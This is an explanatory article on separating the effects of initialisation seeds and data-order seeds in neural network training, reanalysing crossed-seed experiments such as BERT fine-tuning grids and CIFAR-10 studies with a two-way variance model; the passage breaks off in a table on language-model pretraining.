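# Separating the effects of initialisation seeds and data-order seeds on what neural networks learn

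## What a random seed controls in training

In machine learning, a random seed is a whole number that determines the sequence of random numbers a training program uses. Computers generate these numbers by formula, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Training a neural network twice with the same code and data but different seeds produces two different networks, which may score almost equally well on a standard test but solve the task in different ways. Most research on these differences concerns two sources of randomness, the numbers a network starts from and the order of the training examples. Researchers usually change both at once, but a smaller number of experiments vary them one at a time to find out which determines what a network learns.

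### Weights, batches and shuffling

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The multipliers are its weights, and even a small language model has tens of millions of them. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent: the program measures the network's error on some examples, works out for every weight which direction of change would lower that error, and moves all the weights a small step that way. A whole dataset is usually too large to go through at every step, so each step uses a small batch. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto give the update in essentially this form:

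θ ← θ − α · ∂/∂θ Σ C(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)), with the sum running over the examples i in the batch S

Here θ stands for all the weights, α for the step size, and C for the loss when the network outputs f(xᵢ; θ) and the correct answer is yᵢ.

The initial weights θ and the choice of each batch S are random. The weights cannot all start at zero, because identical neurons in a layer would receive identical updates and stay identical, so they usually start as small random numbers. The initialisation seed determines these numbers. To choose the batches, the program normally shuffles the dataset and splits it, often reshuffling before each new pass. The data-order seed determines the resulting order of examples. This order matters because each step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so the same examples in a different order lead the network along a different path.

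### Features, circuits and unfamiliar inputs

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually in the activity of a single unit or as a direction in the combined activity of many. For example, *Curve Detectors* describes neurons that respond to curved lines in an image, which the researchers found in every vision model they explored in detail. Some researchers now use "feature" only for the property of the input and call the network's internal representation of it a "latent", as the forum discussion *What is a circuit?* points out.

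A circuit is a set of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Zoom In* describes one that recognises cars by combining detectors for wheels and for windows.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) behaviour is what a model does on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), small networks learn to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data: the string has as many opening as closing brackets, or the brackets nest properly. Performance on familiar strings therefore does not show which rule a network follows. The OOD test set consists of strings such as ")(", which have equal counts but do not nest. A network that follows the nesting rule rejects all of them and scores 100 per cent, while one that only counts accepts all of them and scores zero.

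### Other sources of randomness

Initialisation and data order are rarely the only random elements in a training run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list three more. Data augmentation randomly alters each example, for instance by flipping an image left to right, to give the network more varied data. Dropout, the best-known form of what they call stochastic regularisation, switches off randomly chosen units at each step to discourage the network from relying too heavily on any of them. The third source is low-level arithmetic. A graphics processor (GPU) adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary from run to run. Each addition rounds its result, so a different order can give a slightly different total.

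Some training methods add randomness beyond initialisation and data order. The image models in *The FID Lottery* (2026), for example, train on images mixed with fresh random noise at every step, so each run uses a third random number generator.

Seeds do not control variation in the arithmetic. Summers and Dinneen could only switch this variation off, which slowed the operations by about 15 per cent. In one test of a single operation, it had changed the output by 0.003 per cent. Most experimenters leave it on, so two runs with identical seeds still diverge. The remaining difference is the noise floor, and any effect attributed to a seed must be larger than that. *The FID Lottery* measures this floor with 24 training runs that share the same initialisation, data order and noise, and so differ only in the arithmetic of several GPUs working together.

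Networks trained with the same seeds can still differ surprisingly after a long run. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) retrained a language model of 160 million weights with its original initialisation and data order, but on eight GPUs instead of the original 32. They measured how well one model could pass a preference for some animal to another through lists of numbers alone, an effect that is strongest when both are copies of the same model. Between the original and its rerun, the effect was only about as strong as between models that share an initialisation but saw the data in different orders. This is one rerun and one unusual measure, but it suggests that matching seeds on different hardware does not reliably produce matching networks.

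### One number, several generators

A training program could give every source of randomness its own seed, as Summers and Dinneen do. To test one source, they vary its seed over, say, 100 runs while holding all the others constant and using deterministic arithmetic. This method is easier to follow when there are fewer sources to control. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) names only two in its language-model runs, and calls their seeds the "train seed" and the "data seed".

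More often, one seed controls several sources of randomness. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a widely used training program, has separate settings called `seed` and `data_seed`, but if users leave `data_seed` empty, `seed` also controls data sampling. In the distillation experiments of Tang and colleagues, one seed fixes the initial values of the newly added weights, the order of the prompts and the random draws by which the model writes its own training text. In the toolkit described in *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026), the seed also determines how the data is split, so a new seed changes which examples the model trains on. Runs in which one seed changes both initialisation and data order are called joint-seed runs, while separated-seed runs change one of the two and hold the other fixed.

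A seed also may not control all the randomness its user expects it to. According to the documentation, the *Trainer* sets its seed when training begins. The seed therefore doesn't affect random weights that a script created earlier, unless the user passes the *Trainer* a function that builds the model. The user who opened the forum thread *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer* had loaded a text classifier before setting the seed, and got different results on each run.

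Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, trained a modified vision-language model, which answers questions about images, with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and published the spread of its benchmark scores. The seed set the initial weights and dropout, but a configuration fault kept it from reaching the generator that shuffles the data. All three runs therefore used the 665,000 training samples in the same order and in the same batches of four. A reader who saw "three seeds" in the results table would have assumed these were joint-seed runs, in which the data order also varies.

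Liu and Wu disclose the fault and attribute the spread to initialisation alone, but the same seed also set dropout, so the spread would include the effect of any dropout that was active. They describe the spread as a lower bound on what full reseeding would produce. That is true on average over data orders, but the one order they used could give a wider spread than usual, and three runs are too few to tell. Tang and colleagues found a related fault in a set of public Pythia language models, which were meant to have different initialisations but had all reverted to the original one.

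### Three meanings of "initialisation"

"Initialisation" has at least three meanings in this literature, and results for one do not automatically apply to another. Liu and Wu use it for the starting weights of a single new layer, about 3 per cent of their model, and keep all the other weights frozen at values from earlier training.

In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the network starts with no knowledge, and the initialisation seed fixes essentially everything about it. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 language models from this state, at five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. (A few components, such as offsets that begin at zero, are the same under every seed.)

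Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained network to a particular task. Usually only a small output layer is new, so the initialisation seed sets only that layer's starting weights, and runs with different seeds still begin with nearly all their weights in common. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) fine-tuned the language model BERT with one seed for the output layer's starting weights and another for the data order.

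Training can also start from one of several pretrained networks. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, took seven networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each one with 14 different data orders. For most of them, the choice of network mattered far more than the order of the fine-tuning data. It would be misleading to report this as evidence that initialisation matters more than data order, because each network's starting weights already contain the result of its pretraining, including the order in which it saw the pretraining data.

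The distinction between a pretrained starting point and a random one matters for any argument about what was in a network before it learned. Finding useful features in a randomly initialised network would be a much stronger result than finding them in a pretrained one, where they are expected because pretraining produced them.

### Reordering examples and changing them

In the simplest form of data-order variation, the examples stay fixed and only their sequence changes. In the bracket experiments, each network passes five times over a training set of 200,000 strings, and a "shuffle seed" sets the order within each pass. Every network therefore sees the same million presentations, whatever the seed. Shuffling changes which strings share a batch, and so which strings together determine a given training step, but it does not alter the strings themselves.

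In language model training, the data seed can change the content of the training examples as well as their order. The program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of equal length, a process called packing. If it shuffles the documents before packing them, a new seed changes which documents are adjacent and where the cuts fall. The code behind the Pythia models does this, with sequences of 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words) in batches of 1,024. Each seed therefore produces its own set of sequences, which is why van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order". A paragraph may follow the end of one unrelated document in one run and a different one in the next, so the model predicts the same words from different preceding text. An effect of the data seed in such models may come from the order of the sequences or from their content.

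A shared seed alone does not guarantee the same data order. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, notes that two runs have the same data order only if they train on the same packed sequences, which requires the same maximum sequence length and the same tokenisation. As a compromise, it accepts a fixed relative order, even if a given sequence falls into a different update.

### Why joint-seed runs cannot separate the causes

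Suppose a network with initialisation 1 and data order 1 learns some feature, and a network with initialisation 2 and data order 2 does not. Initialisation 1 may favour the feature whatever the data order, data order 1 may favour it whatever the starting weights, or the feature may appear only when the two are combined. Distinguishing these explanations requires two more runs, initialisation 1 with order 2 and initialisation 2 with order 1. Adding more joint seeds, each of which sets both the initialisation and the data order, does not help. A hundred joint seeds cover only a hundred of the ten thousand possible pairs, and no initialisation or order appears in more than one of them.

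In a crossed design, researchers train networks with every combination of a set of initialisation seeds and a set of data-order seeds. They can then estimate each seed's main effect, which is the variation it causes on average across values of the other seed, and the interaction, which is the variation that depends on the particular pairing.

Holding one seed fixed helps separate the two effects. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between language models with 1.3 billion weights whose seeds changed both initialisation and data. Substantial variation remained in additional runs with the data order fixed, so different starting weights are enough to produce it. Those runs do not show whether different data orders alone would also be enough.

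Yang and Park's results show how misleading a joint seed can be. They pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the geometry of cities, with one seed per run for both initialisation and data order. The final pretraining losses were all within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task using groups of cities from the same region, and tested it on groups that mixed regions. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. In this setting, the best runs did well because of how their initialisation and data order were paired, not because of their starting weights alone. When Yang and Park recombined the initialisations and data orders of ten runs, a run's original score predicted neither how well its initialisation would do with other orders nor how well its order would do with other initialisations.

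The same ambiguity affects a popular explanation of why networks differ. On this view, which can be called selection from initial structure, training strengthens some of the features or subnetworks already present in the random starting weights, so those weights determine what the network learns. If so, networks that share an initialisation should learn largely the same features even when their data orders differ, and networks with different initialisations should diverge even when their data orders match. Joint-seed runs cannot test either prediction because they never change one seed while holding the other fixed.

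## Attributing variation when both seeds are crossed

A crossed design produces a grid of results. Runs in the same row share an initialisation seed, runs in the same column share a data-order seed, and each cell contains one network's score, such as its test accuracy. The best-known grids come from Jesse Dodge and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times for *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They correctly concluded that initialisation and data order contribute about equally to the variation between runs. But their figures also imply that neither seed explains much on its own, and that most of the variation depends on the pairing of the two seeds or on noise.

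### The two-way model

The standard model for such a grid splits every score into five parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (ab)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the score of the network trained with initialisation i and data order j, and μ is the average score over all possible pairs. The initialisation effect aᵢ is how far networks with initialisation i score above or below μ, averaged over data orders. The order effect bⱼ is the same quantity for data order j, averaged over initialisations. The interaction (ab)ᵢⱼ is whatever the pair adds beyond aᵢ + bⱼ. The residual εᵢⱼ is the difference between one run's score and the average over many reruns with the same two seeds. It contains the noise floor and any other randomness that neither seed controls.

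An invented example shows how main effects and interaction differ. Suppose initialisation 1 scores 80 with order 1 and 60 with order 2, while initialisation 2 scores 60 with order 1 and 80 with order 2. Each initialisation and each order averages 70, so both main effects are zero, although scores range from 60 to 80. If reruns give the same scores, all the variation is interaction. Now suppose initialisation 1 scores 80 with order 1 and 70 with order 2, while initialisation 2 scores 70 and 60. Changing either seed then shifts the score by 10 points regardless of the other seed, so there is no interaction.

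If selection from initial structure is right, initialisation should have a large main effect. A large interaction would mean that the starting weights matter, but that predicting the result from them also requires knowing the data order.

Nobody is interested in seed 7 for its own sake. A seed is one draw from a huge supply of possible seeds, and the question is how much scores vary across that supply. Statisticians call this a random-effects model. Meier, in *Random Effects*, gives the example of machine operators picked at random from a large pool. If the parts of the model are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add up:

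σ²(total) = σ²(a) + σ²(b) + σ²(ab) + σ²(ε)

Each term divided by the total is the share of the variation that comes from that source.

These shares describe seeds in general only if the experimenter picked the seeds at random. When Yang and Park compared the effects of pretrained networks and fine-tuning orders, they chose seven networks to cover the full range from very good to very bad, and the choice of network accounted for 89.9 per cent of the variance. With 43 networks picked at random, it accounted for 73.6 per cent.

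### One run per cell

Most crossed experiments train only one network for each pair of seeds, because every additional run takes as much compute as the first. With one run per pair, an interaction between the seeds can't be distinguished from noise. If a cell scores 5 points more than expected from its row and column, the cause may be that combination of seeds or chance variation in the run, and only a second run with the same two seeds could show which.

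Meier's *Factorial Treatment Structure* explains the problem by counting degrees of freedom. A 25 by 25 grid of scores has 625. The overall mean uses one, the row effects 24 and the column effects 24. The interaction uses the remaining 576, so the full model fits every score perfectly and leaves nothing from which to estimate the noise. Analysts usually drop the interaction and treat everything left over as error, which makes the error estimate too large if there is an interaction.

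Song describes a partial remedy, Tukey's test for additivity, in *Two-Factor Studies with One Case per Treatment*. It tests for only one kind of interaction, which is proportional to the product of the two main effects. It could detect, for example, that bad data orders do more harm to networks with bad initialisations. It would miss the interaction in the first invented example above, because both main effects there are zero.

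If the hardware is deterministic and every source of randomness is seeded, a rerun with the same seeds reproduces the first run exactly, so the residual is zero. Any variation not explained by the separate effects of the two seeds is then interaction. This need not mean that certain initialisations and data orders suit each other in any interesting way, since training can amplify even a tiny change into a different network.

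### The BERT experiment

Dodge and colleagues used BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, and four tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases in MRPC, whether one sentence follows from another in RTE, whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and whether a film review is positive in SST. The first three tasks have between 2,500 and 8,600 training examples each, while SST has 67,000.

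The initialisation seed set only the 2,048 weights of the output layer, or 0.0006 per cent of the model. For MRPC, RTE and CoLA, the researchers ran every pairing of 25 initialisation seeds and 25 data-order seeds once, for a total of 625 runs per task. For SST they did the same with 15 of each, for a total of 225 runs. Dropout was on, and the paper does not say which seed controlled it, so its contribution could be in either seed's main effect or in the remainder.

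The differences between runs were large enough to change how BERT compared with other models. On RTE, the best run reached 77.3 per cent accuracy, whereas earlier papers had reported about 70 per cent for the same model. On MRPC, the best run beat the published results of several newer models.

To compare the two seeds, Dodge and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores across data orders for each initialisation seed, then averaged these standard deviations. They did the same for each data-order seed across initialisations. The first three columns of figures below are theirs, on a scale where 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy (CoLA uses a correlation coefficient instead). The last three follow from the variance model.

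| Task | SD with initialisation fixed | SD with order fixed | SD of all runs | Initialisation alone | Order alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| RTE | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| CoLA | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| SST | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0% | 27% | 73% |

### From standard deviations to shares

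With the initialisation fixed, scores can still vary because of the order, the interaction and the noise. Subtracting this variance from the total therefore leaves the main effect of initialisation:

σ²(a) = σ²(total) − σ²(initialisation fixed)

For MRPC, the total variance is 0.061² = 0.003721 and the variance with initialisation fixed is 0.058² = 0.003364. The difference, 0.000357, is the main effect of initialisation, about 10 per cent of the total. The same calculation with the order fixed gives 0.003721 − 0.003481 = 0.000240, or about 6 per cent, for the main effect of order. The remaining 84 per cent is interaction and noise, which cannot be separated with only one run per cell.

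The two standard deviations for MRPC are close because both include that 84 per cent. Whenever the remainder is large, fixing either seed removes little of the variation, so the two seeds look about equally important, as they would even if neither had a main effect. "Comparable contributions" therefore correctly describes two small main effects beside a much larger remainder, but it does not mean that each seed accounts for about half of the variation.

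These percentages are rough because the published figures have only two or three significant digits. For MRPC, rounding alone allows a range of about 6 to 13 per cent for initialisation and 3 to 10 per cent for order. For SST, the ranges are 0 to 7 per cent for initialisation and 21 to 32 per cent for order.

The other errors make the main effects look larger than they are, so apart from rounding, their percentages are upper limits. Dodge and colleagues averaged standard deviations, whereas the model needs averaged variances. Unless all the standard deviations are equal, squaring their average gives a smaller number than averaging the variances, which makes the variation within a seed too low and the seed's main effect too high. If the formula for the standard deviation divides by the number of runs instead of one less, a grid with no main effects will typically show a main effect of about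 4 per cent for each seed with 25 runs per row, and 6 per cent with 15.

On SST, unlike the other tasks, data order has a larger main effect than initialisation. Dodge and colleagues suggest this is because a larger dataset offers more data to reorder and more updates to move the network away from its starting weights. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one dataset, where the variation is tiny. A standard deviation of 0.0028 amounts to between two and three of the 873 validation sentences.

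### Are some seeds better than others?

Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are consistently better than others. For each task, they picked the initialisations with the highest and lowest average scores and tested whether the two averages differed. They did the same for data orders. All eight comparisons were significant at p < 0.05.

The problem with this comparison is that the seeds were chosen by their scores. The best and worst of 25 averages will differ even if every seed is equally good. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread for every seed, chance alone will typically produce a p-value of about 0.008. With 15 seeds, as in SST, the typical value is about 0.02.

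A fair test must account for the selection. It can use the studentized range distribution, which applies to the difference between the largest and smallest of several means (OnlineStatBook, *Studentized Range Distribution*). Under the same assumptions, the published p-value would have to be below roughly 0.0006 for 25 seeds, or 0.002 for 15, to count as significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Task | p, best against worst initialisation | p, best against worst order | Approximate threshold after allowing for selection |
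|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.000002 | 0.0083 | 0.0006 |
| RTE | 0.00028 | 0.0032 | 0.0006 |
| CoLA | 0.0070 | 0.011 | 0.0006 |
| SST | 0.033 | 0.000013 | 0.002 |

Three of the eight comparisons pass: initialisation on MRPC and RTE, and order on SST. Most of the others are close to what chance would give. The thresholds are approximate because scores on the three smaller tasks are not normally distributed. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the large number of runs to compensate. After the correction, there is good evidence that some seeds are better than others on some tasks, but much weaker evidence that this holds for both kinds of seed on every task.

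The p-values also cast doubt on the 21 per cent share for initialisation on CoLA. If initialisation had a main effect that large, and the spread were similar for every seed, the best and worst of the 25 seeds would typically be more than seven standard errors apart, and the p-value would be far below one in a million, but the published value is 0.007. A likely explanation is that a few very bad runs gave some seeds a huge standard deviation while others had a small one. Averaging standard deviations exaggerates the main effect most when they are this uneven.

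A further claim is that some initialisations do well across tasks. All four tasks have two possible answers, so the same seed gives the output layer the same starting weights in each. Initialisation seed 12 had the best average on CoLA and RTE, the second best on MRPC and the third best on SST. This is unlikely to be pure luck. If the rankings were random and independent, the chance that at least one of the 15 seeds common to all four tasks would have a rank sum this low is about 1 in 450.

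However, Dodge and colleagues singled out seed 12 only after seeing the results, and they did not test it on a fifth task. All four grids also used the same pretrained model and training procedure. On MRPC, RTE and CoLA, some runs failed completely, so a seed could have a high average because fewer of its runs failed. Seed 12 may therefore make runs less likely to fail because of a fault in the training procedure, which is a much narrower advantage than providing useful features at the start.

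### Failed runs and the optimiser

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) investigated those failures in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They counted a run as failed if it ended up no better than always giving the most common answer. In failed runs the training loss hardly changed, so the networks had not even learned the training examples. The gradients, which determine how each weight changes, had almost vanished in all but the top layers.

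Part of the cause was a missing correction in the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The standard choice, Adam, keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so Adam includes a correction for this bias. The version released with BERT left it out. With the usual settings, the correction multiplies the step size at step t by

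√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

This factor is about 0.32 at the first step, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.31 at the hundredth. Without the correction, early updates are three to six times as large as intended. The effect fades in long training runs, but RTE has so few examples that fine-tuning ends after about 470 steps, when updates are still about 60 per cent too large.

Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of 3. Over 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 25.6 points to 1.8 on CoLA and from 3.9 to 0.8 on MRPC, reducing the variance by factors of about 200 and 24. On RTE, the standard deviation fell only from 4.5 to 2.7, but the original procedure's average accuracy was 50.9 per cent, so most of its runs had presumably failed and therefore had similar scores.

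They also tested the common explanation that small datasets make fine-tuning unstable. When they cut the training sets to 1,000 examples, many more runs failed. When they then trained on those 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full dataset, the variation returned almost to its original level, so the number of steps mattered more than the number of examples.

Some variation remained after the failures were gone. Networks with almost the same training loss still differed noticeably in accuracy on new examples. This variation matters most for the question of which features a network learns. In the BERT grids, it is mixed with the much larger difference between runs that trained and runs that did not, so the shares for MRPC, RTE and CoLA may largely reflect which pairs of seeds caused a failure.

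Mosbach and colleagues did not vary the two seeds separately, so their results cannot show how much of the remaining variation comes from each. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, also blamed the missing correction. Without it, 48 per cent of their RTE runs scored below 55 per cent, close to guessing. They then repeated the crossed experiment on RTE with the corrected optimiser, using ten seeds for initialisation and ten for data order and dropout together. The standard deviation was again roughly the same whichever seed was fixed.

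The failures were therefore not the only reason the two seeds looked equally important. But Zhang and colleagues compared the same two overlapping quantities as Dodge and colleagues, and their result is just as compatible with two small main effects and a large remainder.

In a second set of runs, they also replaced the top five of BERT's 24 layers with random weights. The initialisation seed now controlled a much larger part of the network, yet the scores varied less. The number of weights a seed controls is evidently a poor guide to how much variation it causes.

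### Crossed experiments since 2020

Many fine-tuning studies, such as *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), still use joint-seed runs. This is reasonable for testing whether one training recipe beats another by more than the usual variation between runs, since that test depends only on the total variation.

In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) report the most extensive later study of fine-tuning that varies the sources separately. They fine-tuned BERT and the related model RoBERTa on seven text-classification tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each. Besides initialisation and data order, they varied which examples had labels and how the data was split into training and test sets. To study one source, they picked a random setting for all the others, trained ten networks that differed only in that source, and calculated the standard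 deviation. They repeated this for 100 settings of the other sources and called the average the contributed standard deviation.

Repeating the measurement guards against an unlucky choice of fixed setting. This risk is clearest in their experiments on in-context learning, where a model sees examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. For one model, varying the order of the examples with everything else fixed at one setting gave a standard deviation of 3.0 points, more than the 2.2 points from varying all sources together. Averaged over 20 settings, the standard deviation from order was 0.9 points. Runs that vary one seed while holding the other at a single value carry the same risk.

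In fine-tuning, initialisation and data order again contributed similar amounts of variation. For BERT on SST, initialisation contributed a standard deviation of 0.83 points and data order 0.85. On MRPC, the figures were 2.18 and 2.08. Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the two contributions never differed by more than about a fifth.

The contributed standard deviation still includes interactions, although Pecher and colleagues present their method as a way to remove their effects. Averaging over settings stops the result from depending on one particular setting. But whenever the effect of an initialisation depends on the data order, scores vary across initialisations within each setting, and averaging keeps that variation. For BERT on SST, the squares of the four sources' contributed standard deviations add up to more than three times the total variance. They would add up to the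 total variance if the sources acted independently, but each contributed standard deviation includes interactions and noise that the others include too.

Their importance score compares the contributed standard deviation with the variation from all other sources. By this measure, both seeds matter for BERT on tasks with two possible answers and matter much less on tasks with many. On DB-Pedia, which has the most categories of the seven, changing the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.12 points and changing the data order gave 0.10, against 0.36 overall. Squared, these figures are about 11 and 8 per cent of the overall variance, even with interactions included. Most of the variation came from the choice of training and test examples.

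Other experiments extend the comparison beyond fine-tuning. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* combines three data-order seeds with five initialisation seeds and finds that they influence out-of-distribution accuracy to a similar degree. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the standard deviation of a language model's loss was 0.0082 with both seeds varying, 0.0076 with only initialisation varying and 0.0072 with only order varying. A large remainder would produce this pattern, but with five runs per condition, each standard deviation could easily be off by a third.

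Yang and Park's grid of ten initialisations and ten data orders is closer to the original question, because its initialisation seeds set the weights of the whole network before pretraining. A run's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with its initialisation's average score across the 90 new pairs, and 0.02 with its data order's average across them. The initialisation from the run with the best original score averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and that run's data order averaged 0.18 with other initialisations.

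Yang and Park interpret this as an interaction. The grid makes a dominant main effect unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate one. With only ten runs, the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of −0.12 extends from about −0.7 to 0.55. A main effect of initialisation that accounted for 30 per cent of the variance would produce a correlation of about 0.5, which is inside that range.

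The grid also has only one run per cell. The two best new pairs scored 0.36 and 0.35, each higher than both of the runs that supplied its seeds. These seeds may work well together, but some of the advantage could be luck, because these are the top 2 of 90 single runs. Training the same two pairs again would show how much of the advantage was luck.

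## Why changing one seed can produce almost all the variation

In most crossed experiments, neither seed explains much of the variation on its own. A likely reason is that training is sensitive to initial conditions. If two runs differ very slightly at the start, each training step can enlarge the difference, until the two networks differ as much as networks that share no seed. Any source of randomness can create that first small difference, so changing only the initialisation or only the data order can produce nearly as much variation as changing both.

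### How a small difference grows

Suppose two runs use the same batches, and their weights are θ and θ + δ, where δ is tiny. The gradients at the two points differ slightly, so after one step of plain gradient descent with step size α the difference is approximately

δ′ ≈ (I − αH) δ

Here I is the identity matrix, and H contains the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how its slope changes. Along a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the difference between the two runs by 1 − αh. Where the loss curves upwards and the step is small enough, this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the runs move closer together. Where the loss curves downwards, h is negative and the factor is above 1, so the runs move apart.

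If the difference grew by 1 per cent per step, it would become 100 million times larger in about 1,850 steps, and training runs often last tens of thousands of steps. The growth eventually stops, because the approximation holds only while δ is small. Once two runs have reached unrelated solutions, they are about as far apart as any two independent runs.

A linear model has no hidden layers, and its usual loss never curves downwards, so small differences should not grow. Summers and Dinneen tested this by changing a single weight very slightly before training, and their linear models still gave identical answers on every test image. When they added one fully connected hidden layer, the same kind of change produced a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points in accuracy.

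### The smallest possible change

Their main experiments, published in 2021, used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Each row below comes from 100 networks of 14 layers, trained for 500 passes over the 50,000 training images.

| What varied | SD of accuracy (points) | Test images that two networks classified differently |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
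| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, Summers and Dinneen picked a random weight in the first layer and changed it to the next number 32-bit arithmetic can represent. In their example, the weight changes from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, a difference of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The step is smaller for weights closer to zero, and the paper's headline figure is 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

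In that example, the accuracies of the original and altered networks were 0.18 percentage points apart after one pass over the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training they were close again, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. The networks themselves probably still differed, because pairs that began one bit apart classified about a tenth of the test images differently on average.

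If changing one bit is enough, any source that alters the weights at all should produce at least this much variation. This explains why rounding errors on a GPU can matter as much as a new set of starting weights. The pattern also held for a small recurrent language model. The standard deviation of its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 0.20 when only the initialisation varied, 0.18 when everything varied and 0.19 after one-bit changes.

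The amplification is not always complete. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, networks whose initial weights differed by one bit classified 0.30 per cent of the test images differently, compared with 0.56 per cent when all sources of randomness varied. The gap was similar for a network with one convolutional hidden layer trained on CIFAR-10, at 6.4 per cent compared with 12.7 per cent.

### Why the variances do not add up

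In the table above, the squared standard deviations of the four separate sources add up to 3.2 times the variance with everything varying. As in the fine-tuning experiments of Pecher and colleagues, the reason is that every one-source experiment includes interactions and noise. For two seeds, the variance model gives these parts:

Only initialisation varies: σ²(a) + σ²(ab) + σ²(ε)

Only data order varies: σ²(b) + σ²(ab) + σ²(ε)

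The total variance includes the interaction σ²(ab) and the noise σ²(ε) only once, but each experiment's variance includes both, so the sum of the two experiments' variances exceeds the total by σ²(ab) + σ²(ε).

In an extreme case, a program could join the two seeds into one long number and use it to seed a random number generator. Changing either seed would give an unrelated result, so changing one alone would produce as much variation as changing both. But neither seed would have a main effect, because averaging over all values of one seed would give the same result for every value of the other. Training that completely amplifies small differences behaves much like this program.

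An experiment that varies only the initialisation therefore captures all the variation except the main effect of data order. If the spread is as large as when both seeds vary, order has no main effect, but the main effect of initialisation could account for anything from none to all of the variance. Ruling out a main effect of initialisation requires the opposite experiment, in which varying order alone also produces the full spread.

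The runs in *Physics of Language Models* that varied only the initialisation therefore don't show whether some initialisations are better than others in general, or whether each does well with some data orders and badly with others.

Fixing the other seed at a single value also risks an unlucky choice. Summers and Dinneen point out that this can produce odd results, such as a one-bit change seeming to cause more variation than a new initialisation. They repeated some experiments with other fixed values and reached the same general conclusions, but they note that only a full crossed design would resolve the discrepancies.

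### The effect of training length

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 runs per condition and separate seeds for initialisation, data order and augmentation. After 64 passes over the data, varying the initialisation alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points and varying all three gave 0.160, a difference that is not statistically significant.

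Changing the initialisation seed alone produced 97.5 per cent of the total variance. The remaining 2.5 per cent is the variance that order and augmentation would cause whatever the initialisation, though with sampling error it could be anywhere from zero to about 8 per cent. Changing only the order or only the augmentation also produced about the full spread, so the main effect of initialisation must be small too.

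The result was different after only one pass of training. The standard deviation was 1.33 points when all three sources varied, and varying any one source alone produced 60 to 75 per cent of the total variance. The three separate variances therefore add up to 180 to 225 per cent of the total. They would add up to 100 per cent if the sources were independent, and to 300 per cent if amplification were complete. Interactions were thus already large after one pass, but the sources still had separate effects.

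Jordan also multiplied a single starting weight by 1.001. In short training runs, the altered and unaltered networks classified 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of test images differently, compared with about 8.5 per cent for networks with entirely different seeds. After 128 passes through the training data, the figures were 5.14 and 5.19 per cent, so the gap had almost closed.

Differences in training length and step size could explain why earlier studies disagreed. Jordan lists three, of which two found that initialisation mattered more than data order and one found the opposite. One of the two that found initialisation mattered more used a smaller step size than was best, which may have slowed the growth of small differences. BERT fine-tuning often lasts only three passes over the data, so small differences may not be fully amplified there either.

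### Language-model pretraining

The 2025 experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* extend the comparison to language models with 300 million weights, which made 16 passes over 200 million tokens of web text. Unrounded, the standard deviations in loss were 0.008207 with both seeds varying, 0.007605 with only initialisation varying and 0.007213 with only data order varying. The variance model turns these three figures into shares:

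| Part of the variation | Calculation (variances × 10⁻⁵) | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.008207² | 6.74 | 100% |
| Initialisation alone | 6.74 − 5.20 | 1.53 | 23% |
| Data order alone | 6.74 − 5.78 | 0.95 | 14% |
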